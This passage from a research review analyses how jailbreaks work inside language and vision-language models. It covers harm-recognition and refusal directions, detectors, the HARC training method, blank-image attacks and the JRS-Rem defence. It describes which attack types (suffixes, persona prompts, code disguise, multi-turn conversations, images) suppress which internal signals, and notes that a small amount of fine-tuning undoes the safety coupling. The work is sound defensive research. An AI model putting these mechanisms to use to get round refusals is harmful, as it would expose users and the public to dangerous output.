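Moving the state along the harmfulness direction reversed the answer in both cases. Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests mostly did not change the "No" answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model perceives the request, and that the refusal direction mainly makes the model produce words of refusal.

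One objection is that the test counts "No" as a refusal token, although "No" directly answers the question. A model that was refusing would decline to answer, so on this view the test shows that the refusal direction did not cause a refusal. Zhao and colleagues reply that the direction is named for its effect, which is to make the model produce words that mean refusal. Whether the model declines or says "No" depends on the context, and they would expect a mixture of the two if the model were not limited to a fixed choice of answers.

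The reply settles the terminology, but the cake example still has a problem. If the refusal direction promotes the word "No" whatever the question, the model would say "No" even if the direction had also made the cake seem dangerous. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model still judged the cake harmless. The bomb example is better evidence, because a direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely, and the refusal direction made it less likely. Asking for "A" or "B" instead of "Certainly" or "No" would remove the problem with the cake example, because neither letter sounds like a refusal.

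A later retest was less clear. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added a harmfulness direction and counted how often the model's judgment flipped. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 33% of replies flipped. On Llama 3.1 8B, 23% flipped at first, but in a second test that included random directions of the same size, the harmfulness direction flipped none and pushed replies slightly toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen result alone. Zhao and colleagues used different models, so their result may still hold, but it shouldn't be assumed for every model.

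### Using the harm signal as a detector

If the harm signal remains when refusal fails, a developer could use it to detect attacks. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's state is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. They tested it on successful attacks, including optimized suffixes, persuasion and handwritten templates, and compared it with Llama Guard 3.

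Latent Guard was about as accurate as Llama Guard 3 on some attacks and more accurate on others. The largest reported gap was on persuasion prompts, which argue for a harmful request. On Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8%. The attacks had all succeeded, so Qwen2 was evidently answering many requests while its internal state still resembled the one harmful requests produce. This is evidence that the detected prompts did not work by suppressing the model's recognition of harm, though the quarter that Latent Guard missed may have done so.

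A detector that flagged every request would also catch every successful attack. Zhao and colleagues therefore include harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, and report that Latent Guard handles these particularly well.

Zhao and colleagues also found that training models to accept harmful instructions had minimal impact on their internal belief about harmfulness. The retrained models answered harmful requests but still represented them as harmful. So the ability to register harm doesn't depend on the tendency to refuse, at least after this kind of training.

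Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a newer detector that follows a harm score through all the model's layers instead of reading it at one. The score tends to rise steadily with depth on harmful prompts, while on harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. They measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the detector scored 98.4 with OLMo2 7B, compared with 96.9 for the best of four separate safety classifiers. With the other three models, the detector scored between 92.1 and 95.8, below that classifier.

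This detector provides less evidence on the question here. It reads the last token of the prompt and learns only from labels of harmful and safe, so it may be using the refusal signal as well as the harm signal. Good detection shows that some trace of the attack or its purpose remains in the model, but it doesn't show which process the trace belongs to.

### Is there one harm signal for every kind of harm?

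Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent across them. Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoder features.

A universal adversarial input has to work on requests about fraud, violence and disinformation. If a model represents these harms differently but uses much the same refusal signal for all of them, the input could affect every category more easily through refusal than through harmfulness. That would make it somewhat less plausible that the input carries a general harmfulness. The differences would have to be large to matter much, though, because harmfulness directions that differ by category can still share a general component.

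Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to accept unsafe content in one area starts to behave unsafely in others. They suggest that the training may alter a shared, superficial representation of refusal, but they leave testing this to later work.

### Attacks that affect different signals

In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that persona prompts lowered only the refusal signal, rewriting requests lowered only the harm recognition signal, and disguising requests as code lowered both. They measured these signals at layer 27 of 32, before the model wrote anything. The other studies so far treat jailbreaks mainly as separating harm recognition from refusal.

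The rewritten requests had lower harm readings than ordinary harmless requests. Chua and colleagues think this is because the rewriting makes requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. But the refusal reading stayed active, even though the attacks succeeded. If a low harm signal had switched refusal off, as suppressed recognition predicts, the refusal reading should have fallen too. Either something outweighed the refusal signal, as in pushed compliance, or the refusal reading doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

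On Llama, the persona and code attacks suppressed the refusal direction, but the rewritten requests did not. Chua and colleagues' summary, that successful attacks suppress this direction, fits only some of their Llama results, and it fits Qwen2.5 7B even less well. On Qwen, persona prompts and rewritten requests both had moderate to high readings for harm and refusal, with the persona prompts closer to openly harmful requests. Only the code attack resembled harmless requests on both measures. The same type of attack can therefore have different internal effects on different models.

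Some attacks spread the harmful request over a conversation, so no single message looks very harmful. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studies three such attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using the token positions from Zhao and colleagues. As the conversation went on, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart at the end of the user's message. Removing the earlier messages generally made them harder to tell apart, so the signal depended on more than the latest message.

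Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. Their evidence is correlational, and later messages may just state the harmful aim more openly. The harmfulness directions from different attacks also weren't very similar, so part of each may reflect the style of the attack. Their "refusal-related" direction is the difference between successful and failed attacks, which may not represent refusal. The results make it unlikely that every attack hides harm from the model, but they don't show what else prevents refusal.

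### Harm signals during the answer

The model's state while it reads the prompt can't show what happens once it starts to write, so Chua and colleagues computed two more directions from its average state over the first 32 tokens of an answer. The answer-side harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless answers. They obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the model. The answer-side refusal direction is the difference between the average states for refusals and for harmful answers to the same requests.

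The harm signal often came back in the models' answers. On Llama, answers to persona prompts and rewritten requests had strong harm readings, close to those for openly harmful requests, even though the rewritten requests had looked harmless beforehand. Answers to code-disguised requests had weaker readings but were still distinguishable from harmless answers. The pattern was similar on Qwen.

Chua and colleagues describe this as the model recognizing harmful content as it writes. The refusal reading also returned for the persona prompts and rewritten requests, but they argue it came too late to change the course of the answer.

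Kwon provides some causal evidence about timing, though for fixed openings instead of these attacks. Kwon added the harm direction back at different points in an attacked answer from a small Alibaba model. Adding it throughout a short stretch at the start restored refusal on 41% of harmful requests. Adding it only in the first half of that stretch restored refusal on 42%, while adding it only in the second half did so on 6%, even at twice the strength. A harm signal that appears after the first few words may therefore do little to stop the answer.

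Different attacks produce their strongest signals at different points in the answer, so for the main comparison Chua and colleagues read each category at its own peak token. This makes a signal look stronger than it would at a typical or randomly chosen token. A brief rise would also look much like a lasting one, so the result shows that the signal appears at some point in the answer but not that it stays high while the model writes. The comparison with harmless answers is still useful if their peaks were chosen in the same way.

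Harm signals often return, but some evidence suggests that they don't always. Husieva and Alvarez describe an earlier study of Llama 3 8B by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which the model's representation of its own answer moved toward the harmless region as a conversation attack progressed. This evidence is limited because the study used only five handmade attacks and measured similarity to single-message examples, which might have been a poor guide to the region the harmful answers moved into.

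Once a model begins a harmful answer, that text becomes part of its input. The harm signal should therefore rise after any successful attack, including one that only switched refusal off, so a strong signal during the answer doesn't favour the view that adversarial inputs carry harmfulness.

### Training the signals to rise together

If attacks work by separating harm from refusal, linking the two should make them less effective. Chua and colleagues tried this with a training method called HARC, for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. For each prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the state at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the same for the refusal direction at a template token. The penalty for a harmful prompt is

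$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the level that both should reach. For a harmless prompt it is

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a harm reading of 0.6 but a refusal reading of 0.1. The penalty is 0.4, all of it from the refusal reading, so training pushes that reading up. The same kind of penalty applies while the model answers, where it can catch requests that looked harmless at first. Further terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

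The next table compares the result with ordinary refusal training on the same data. All figures are percentages. The last row shows the share of harmless requests refused in XSTest, which includes many questions that only sound dangerous.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: original / ordinary training / HARC | Qwen2.5 7B: original / ordinary training / HARC |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten requests | 47.0 / 4.7 / 6.0 | 74.8 / 15.7 / 14.0 |
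| Persuasion | 65.5 / 3.7 / 1.0 | 72.8 / 27.5 / 4.0 |
| Nested fiction | 24.5 / 9.0 / 1.0 | 63.7 / 9.0 / 1.0 |
| Code disguise | 35.0 / 45.5 / 29.0 | 41.7 / 50.5 / 34.0 |
| Average attack success | 43.0 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 25.7 / 13.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.9 / 23.9 / 3.5 | 9.1 / 33.9 / 2.6 |

HARC cut average attack success by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. It also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, and average scores on tests of general ability barely changed. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, success fell below 1% for every attack except code disguise, where it fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

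The fourfold reduction is less striking when compared with ordinary refusal training, which had already reduced average attack success on Llama from 43.0% to 15.7% and did slightly better than HARC on rewritten requests. HARC's clearer advantage is that it doesn't make the model refuse everything that sounds dangerous. This may be partly due to the term that preserves behaviour on harmless prompts, which ordinary training lacked. The results therefore show that the whole method works well, but they aren't a clean test of whether the separation between the signals made the attacks succeed.

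Code-disguised requests remain the hardest case. This fits the account, because the training strengthens an existing harm signal and these requests produce almost none. Chua and colleagues left persona prompts out of the success rates, though they would have been an especially useful test because they showed the clearest separation on Llama. After training, the readings for persona prompts moved into the region of openly harmful requests.

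The link from the harm signal to refusal is also easy to break for anyone who can retrain the model. About 160 harmful training examples were enough to undo it. Chua and colleagues suggest that this weakness comes from changing so little of the model. The harm signal itself seems much harder to remove, based on Zhao and colleagues' finding on fine-tuning.

### How separate the signals are

The evidence for two separate signals varies by model and layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular around layer 27, so in the middle layers, measuring one partly measures the other. In Qwen2.5 7B, the directions had a low similarity of 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network.

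The late separation of the harm and refusal signals on Llama might come after the layers that determine whether the model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson swapped internal states between matched harmful and harmless requests on the same Llama model. Removing harmful content had a consistent effect on refusal below layer 15 but not at layer 16. If refusal is largely determined by then, the distinction measured at layer 27 may no longer affect it. Chua and colleagues report that each attack's pattern extends over a wider band of layers, and that persona prompts activated the harm signal from layer 12 onward. This makes it less likely that the patterns are peculiar to layer 27, but it doesn't show that the two signals were already separate when refusal was determined.

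The harmfulness and refusal directions come from the same harmful and harmless prompts but at different tokens, so their low similarity could reflect how the model's representation changes between those tokens as well as a difference between harm and refusal. In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the harmfulness direction at the end of the request had a similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions came from the end of the request, the similarity was 0.98 after rescaling. Reblitz-Richardson warns that the 0.98 is close to automatic because the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts. For the same reason, a low similarity between positions can't establish that harm and refusal are separate concepts without a causal test.

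Refusal must still depend on the harmfulness direction in some way despite the low similarity, because adding that direction causes refusal. To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of matched requests on OLMo-3 7B, copying directions that represent moral content from the model's state on one request to its state on the other. Reblitz-Richardson increased the number of copied directions from one to 16 and measured the effect on the model's moral judgment and on its refusal signal.

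| Moral directions copied | Share of effect on moral judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying the harmfulness direction alone transferred 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo relies on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgment uses much more of what the model represents. The evidence for this difference is suggestive but not firm, because the confidence interval for an overall measure of it includes zero.

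Removing the refusal direction stopped OLMo from refusing and lowered its accuracy on moral judgments only from 75% to 73%. A similar removal in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Refusal and moral judgment therefore seem largely separable in OLMo but partly linked in Llama. Moral judgment is broader than recognizing a harmful request, so these results don't directly test harm recognition. Still, researchers can't assume that removing refusal from a model leaves its understanding unchanged.

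### Can two signals explain the disagreement over suffixes?

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and others found that adversarial suffixes barely change how a model represents harm. They compared 64 harmful requests with 64 harmless ones on Vicuna 13B and found directions in the model's representations that distinguished new harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a universal suffix or an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase, even though Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful requests with the suffix and 65% with the instruction.

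Strengthening the harm signal where the model already showed one made Vicuna refuse most harmful requests even under attack, while it continued to answer harmless ones. The adversarial suffix had evidently left enough information about harm for this intervention to work. Adding the harmfulness direction to every request instead made Vicuna refuse too many harmless ones.

Separate signals for harm and refusal would reconcile this with the drop in the refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues found under an adversarial suffix. For some jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues saw the refusal signal fall while the harm signal stayed high. In the first version of their abstract, they write that such attacks work "without reversing" the model's belief about harm. In the conference version, they write "without suppressing" it, which is a stronger claim because a harm signal can fall a long way and still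 indicate harm.

Zou and colleagues measured accuracy, not the strength of the harm signal, and accuracy can stay high even when the signal weakens substantially. For example, if harmful requests normally score 8 for harm and harmless ones 2, a suffix that lowers both by 4 would leave them at 4 and −2. A classifier that compares the scores would still separate the two groups perfectly, but a refusal mechanism that triggers at a score of 5 would no longer respond.

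Such a loss may have occurred on Vicuna 13B, the model that Zou and colleagues used. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared harm readings at the end of the instruction with and without several kinds of jailbreak. The readings fell most on Vicuna 13B and much less on MPT 7B. But the size of the fall didn't reliably indicate whether a jailbreak would succeed. On Qwen 14B, one persona attack worked 96.88% of the time with a smaller drop in the readings. The study suggests that some attacks may promote helpfulness enough to outweigh the recognized harm, which is the idea behind pushed compliance.

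The wording of the prompts is another reason for caution. Zou and colleagues took the harmful requests from AdvBench and the harmless ones from ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT, so the two sets differ in style as well as in harm. Adding a suffix doesn't remove these differences.

Separate signals for harm and refusal make the older and newer results compatible, but nobody has shown that they explain the difference. Zou and colleagues didn't measure the refusal signal, and Arditi and colleagues didn't measure harm separately. The two groups also used different suffixes on different models. Chua and colleagues measured both signals but left out optimized suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. The closest evidence comes from the suffixes in Zhao and colleagues' detector test.

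A better test would measure both the harm and refusal signals for the same suffix on one model, with harmless requests as a control. It would have to measure harm after the suffix, which is close to the template tokens, where the two signals are harder to separate and where Ben-Tov and colleagues found most of a suffix's effect.

However, carried harmfulness requires a readiness to write harmful text, and neither signal measures that. The shifts that Scherbakov and colleagues found under suffixes come closer to measuring it, since some were toward concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. But on Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was toward fulfilling requests written in cipher, which is more about getting around a safeguard than about harm.

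## Images that lower refusal of an openly harmful request

Adding a blank image to a harmful request can make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. An optimized image could carry harmfulness, because its maker chose the pixels to bring out harmful answers, but a blank image has no harmful content to carry. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) sent 750 openly harmful requests to several vision-language models, each request alone, with a blank image, and with a picture of the harmful thing it mentioned. The table gives attack success rates in percent, as scored by an automatic judge.

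| Model | Text only | Blank image | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a blank image roughly doubled the success rate on LLaVA-1.5, from 26.13% to 54.13%. The paper gives the increase as 28.13%, but the difference between these figures is 28.00 percentage points. Harmful pictures added 42 points, so a blank image had two-thirds of their effect on this model.

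### What a blank image changes

Adding an image can also make models refuse more. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested 17 open models on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They ran some models both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly made models refuse less in seven settings and more in ten.

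Using both sets of requests let them separate two quantities from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The quantity $d'$ measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and $c$ is the refusal threshold. A higher $c$ means fewer refusals overall.

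Without an image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful requests and 20.9% of harmless ones. With the blank image, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%. Its threshold for refusing rose from 0.25 to 1.10, but $d'$, which measures how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, stayed at about 1.1. If the image had hidden the harm, $d'$ should have fallen.

On some models, the images made refusal depend less on whether a request was harmful. Pixtral-12B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8%, while its refusals of harmless ones barely changed. $d'$, which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, clearly fell in eight of the 22 settings, rose in three and showed no clear change in eleven. Zhang, Feng and colleagues make no claim about what the models recognized.

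Images can lower refusal even after the model has read the request. In 19 settings, the image came after the text, so it couldn't change the model's state at any token of the request. The refusal threshold still moved clearly in 14 of them. Everyday photographs had much the same effect as blank images, but filler text of the same length usually didn't have this effect.

Current models may be less affected when the request is plainly harmful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten newer models on such requests, and a blank image lowered refusal by more than two points on only two of them. The doubling on LLaVA-1.5 is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable current models are, but it shows that an image with no harmful content can weaken refusal.

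### Three groups inside the model

Wei and colleagues argue that a model attacked with images recognizes the harm but fails to refuse, which is close to suppressed refusal. They paired openly harmful text with pictures and divided the inputs into those the model refused and those it answered when it should have refused. They compared both groups with harmless inputs, using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The main analysis covered LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models from the same period.

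They first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, whether or not the model had refused them. The second separated the harmful inputs the model refused from those it answered. Linear probes also distinguished all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and late layers.

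If images stopped the model from recognizing harm, the harmful requests it answered should have resembled harmless ones. They didn't, but the harmless inputs came from a dataset used to train LLaVA to answer questions about images, while the harmful ones came from attack benchmarks. As with other harm probes, differences in wording may have been enough to separate the two groups, and the kinds of pictures also differed.

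The gap between refused and answered requests is also less informative than it looks, because the model's late-layer state just before it responds will reflect whether it is about to refuse.

Wei and colleagues also found that wrong answers often included safety warnings. In one example, LLaVA gave instructions for hacking into a device and then added that hacking is illegal. This warning is more direct evidence that the model recognized the problem, because the output explicitly mentions it. But the model may have recognized the problem only after writing the instructions, much as the harm signal can return during an answer to a text-only attack.

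The count of warnings is probably too high as well. Wei and colleagues searched for words such as "illegal" and "unethical", but also for the phrase "it is essential to", which in their own hacking example introduces advice on covering one's tracks. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses a better method. It has an AI judge decide separately whether an answer shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds the help requested. An answer that shows awareness but still helps counts as "informed compliance".

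### The jailbreak direction

To measure how far an image moves a model from refusing toward answering, Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction. Let $\mu_{\text{jail}}$ be the average state for harmful requests that the model answered, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ the average for those it refused, both at the same layer. The direction is

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

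For a request with text $T$ and image $I$, the total change caused by the image and the part of it along this direction are

$$\Delta h = h(I, T) - h(T), \qquad s = \Delta h \cdot d$$

Wei and colleagues call $s$ the jailbreak-related shift. They usually report $s / \lVert \Delta h \rVert$, the cosine similarity between the total change and the jailbreak direction.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, with an average of $(2, 1)$ for refused requests and $(5, 5)$ for answered ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. If an image changes a request's state from $(1, 2)$ to $(6, 2)$, the total change is $(5, 0)$ and the shift is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$. Dividing the shift by the length of the total change gives 0.6. Another image might change the state by $(4, -3)$, also of length 5, but its shift would be $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$.

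In the middle and late layers, the shift was consistently larger for successful attacks than for refused requests. Its normalized value tended to be above 0.3 for successful attacks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. This held for openly harmful text, for requests whose harm was only in the picture, and for several adversarial attacks.

One of these attacks used images optimized to make LLaVA begin its answer with agreement. Each optimized image was only part of a larger picture that also contained a harmful scene and a written harmful keyword. The attack succeeded 76.1% of the time on LLaVA, compared with 84.9% for pictures with a scene and a keyword but no optimized part. There is little sign that the optimized part contributed anything, so the large shift may come from the rest of the picture. The attack is therefore weak evidence that optimized images and ordinary ones weaken refusal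 in the same way.

The near-zero shift for harmless inputs is also simple to explain, because the model would have had no reason to refuse these ordinary questions even without the image. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues instead used harmless requests that models sometimes refuse, a blank image often changed the refusal rate.

The content of the picture affects how often attacks succeed. Wei and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to harmful pictures and found that clearer pictures produced larger shifts and more successful attacks. They also ranked five pictures for each request by how closely they matched its text. Closer matches produced larger shifts and higher success rates, even though the requests were the same at every rank.

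This could mean pictures carry some harmfulness after all. It could also mean a relevant picture makes the model more likely to answer, or gives it more to write about. The noise experiment can't separate these explanations, because noise hides both the harm and the subject. A harmless picture that closely matched the subject of a harmful request would be a useful comparison.

### What the direction can explain

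Wei and colleagues defined the jailbreak direction using the outcome it is supposed to explain, which is whether the model answers, so answered requests will almost automatically lie further along it than refused ones. Measuring only the change caused by the image and testing on new requests both slightly reduce this circularity. Directions computed from three datasets had cosine similarities above 0.7, so the direction is unlikely to reflect the quirks of one dataset. However, a direction can be a very reliable predictor of whether the model answers without explaining why it does.

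Changing the shift provides better evidence. In LLaVA, removing it lowered attack success from 84.9% to 12.4% on one dataset and from 81.4% to 11.7% on another. Removing an equally large component in a random direction left the rates at 84.2% and 81.7%. When Wei and colleagues instead pushed refused requests along the jailbreak direction, up to 80.1% became successful attacks, compared with at most 1.6% when they pushed in a random direction.

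The direction therefore affects whether the model refuses, as we would expect if it suppressed refusal, pushed the model to comply, or carried a general harmfulness. Wei and colleagues describe a "jailbreak state", but they didn't shift harmless requests along the direction to see whether the answers became harmful.

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) avoided part of the circularity by using a direction that doesn't depend on the outcome, namely the average change that harmless images cause in the model's state. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack images moved the state in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.95), but further. Subtracting the harmless-image direction raised refusal of attack prompts from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

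This suggests that the presence of any image causes much of the change, and that the image's content affects how large the change is. The size of the benefit is uncertain because it depends on how refusals are counted. These rates come from looking for refusal words at the start of the answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average gain across all models and layers fell from 41 points to 8, mainly because the judge already counted most of the original answers as refusals.

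### When the harm is only in the picture

The rival view is that images stop models from perceiving harm. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless inputs on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. The probes were about 90% accurate when a caption replaced the image, but only about 65% with the image itself. A probe trained on the caption inputs classified about 70% of the harmful image inputs as safe.

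In these inputs, the harm was only in the picture. For example, a user might ask how to make "this product" and attach a picture of a bomb. To refuse, the model has to recognize the object, connect it to the question and act on that understanding. A model with poor vision may fail at the first step. Some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to show in a picture.

When the text asks how to build a bomb, the model can recognize the harm without the picture. It is therefore unlikely to miss the harm in Wei and colleagues' inputs, but likely to miss it in Zou, Kang and colleagues' inputs. Each explanation could be right for the inputs its supporters studied. The captions also put the harm into words, so the drop in probe accuracy may partly reflect how well these models understand pictures.

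Some of the evidence for the rival view comes from requests whose text describes the harm. Zou, Kang and colleagues also added blank images to these captioned requests, and the model's state still moved toward that of safe requests. Across their harmful picture inputs, this movement also aligned much more closely with the safe direction in successful attacks than in failed ones.

But they measured this at the last token of the prompt, where the difference between harmless and harmful text may track refusal more than harm. Movement toward "safe" could therefore be a loss of refusal. Measuring harm at the end of the request would help separate the two, provided the image came before the request.

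A stronger result comes from asking the models directly whether requests were harmful. They were less accurate with pictures, and removing the shift toward "safe" raised their accuracy to about the level for text alone, while rarely making them call harmless inputs harmful. If images affected only refusal, removing this shift shouldn't have improved the models' judgments so much. But the harm in these requests was again in the picture, so the result may not apply to openly harmful text.

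Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, come closest to testing the rival view on openly harmful text. They paired the same safe pictures with both harmful and harmless instructions. In a plot of the models' internal states, the harmful and harmless inputs were mixed together, but they were clearly separate when the models received only text.

The mixing may occur because they averaged the states over all the text and image tokens. If the image comes first, the instruction can't affect its tokens, so they are identical for both inputs. With 576 image tokens and 24 text tokens, for example, averaging would reduce any difference in the text to one twenty-fifth of its size. The difference could nearly disappear from the plot while remaining fully available to the model.

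Models can often identify harm that is only visual. In *V-DEAL* (2026), six models correctly described the harmful intent of a video, at least in part, in 1,619 of 1,800 responses. This is evidence against a general inability to perceive visual harm. But the models were asked about the intent, and a model may not work it out while answering an innocent-sounding question.

When the request is openly harmful text, most of this evidence is better explained by the model failing to refuse than by it failing to perceive the harm, though the second explanation remains plausible when the model has to find the harm in a picture.

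### Removing the shift as a defence

Wei and colleagues turned their measurement into a defence called JRS-Rem. Just before the model begins its answer, the defence checks the normalized shift at each layer. If it exceeds 0.2, the defence removes the shift from the state at the last token:

$$h' = h - s\,d$$

In the numerical example, this would change $(6, 2)$ to $(4.2, -0.4)$. The rest of the image's effect remains, so the model can still use the information in the image.

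The next table shows results without and with the defence. The first two columns are attack success rates on openly harmful requests from two datasets. MM-Vet and ScienceQA measure how well the models answer ordinary questions.

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 → 12.4 | 81.4 → 11.7 | 32.1 → 31.6 | 64.0 → 64.0 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 → 2.1 | 73.1 → 5.1 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 62.7 → 62.7 |
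| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 → 6.1 | 73.1 → 5.7 | 39.5 → 38.3 | 81.4 → 81.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 → 0.9 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 54.5 → 54.1 | 86.8 → 85.3 |

The defence also lowered the success rate of the optimized-image attack on LLaVA from 76.1% to 11.3%. For requests whose harmful content was only in the picture, the success rate fell from about 67% to 35.3% on one dataset and 19.1% on the other. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest model in the table, rarely gave harmful answers even without the defence, so there was much less room for improvement.

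Wei and colleagues compared JRS-Rem with a defence by Zou, Kang and colleagues that removes the shift toward "safe". On LLaVA, that defence lowered attack success on HADES only from 84.9% to 72.9%, as one would expect if the model already recognized the harm. On ShareGPT4V, however, it lowered attack success from 71.7% to 26.5%. JRS-Rem also has a built-in advantage, because its direction comes from the difference between refusing and answering.

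In a further test on 100 requests, an attacker who knew how the defence worked optimized a single patch to cover part of every picture. The best version succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 12% for a patch made without considering the defence. The usefulness scores leave a larger gap in the evidence, because they come from ordinary questions, which seldom trigger the defence. Wei and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, which this kind of defence would be most likely to make a model refuse.

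## Moving an internal state from one prompt to another

The carried-harmfulness hypothesis implies that a model can be in a harmful state before any request supplies a goal. If so, an experimenter should be able to copy that state from one prompt into another, such as from a prompt about phishing into a prompt about soup. If the model then writes about phishing, the state contained a topic. If it declines to discuss soup, the state contained refusal or something that leads to it. The hypothesis predicts a third outcome, a soup recipe with tips on poisoning a guest, because the harmfulness would have moved without the topic. Ben-Tov and colleagues' patches between runs of the same request can't distinguish these outcomes, since both runs have the same topic.

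Models have states that work this way for ordinary tasks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that when a model is given examples of a task, a few attention heads carry a compact representation of it. Adding this "function vector" to a new prompt without examples made the model perform the task on that prompt's input. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which used a similar method, inserting a vector raised accuracy from 8.6% to 62.1% on translation tasks and from 12.5% to 82.6% on linguistic ones. The vector determined which task the model performed on the word in the prompt. However, the experiments in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) didn't get function vectors to work this way on Gemma 3.

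### Moving refusal without the topic

An early forum post, *Refusal mechanisms*, describes a simple version of this experiment on refusal, using 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to Llama 2 7B. All of them asked how to make something, so only the object differed. Copying the internal state from a harmful run into a harmless one at the object's token in an early layer effectively turned "pie" into "bomb". Copying it at a template token in the early to middle layers instead made the model refuse, though it still represented the request as one about a pie.

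*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) reports a newer transfer of an internal state between prompts, and evidence that recognizing harm and refusing depend on different layers. The paper studies versions of Llama 3 8B that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One of these, FlexiDepth, gave harmful answers to 41.67% of a set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 8.33% for the full model. Running the skipped layers while the model read the prompt lowered the rate to 9.6%, but running them only while it wrote the answer lowered it to just 36.4%. This agrees with the suffix experiments, where most of the effect came before the model wrote its first word.

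They trained a probe on the last token of the prompt at each layer. By layer 16 of 32, it distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big[s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big]$$

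Here $s$ is the probe's score, and a tie counts as half. The probe therefore ordered about 95 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

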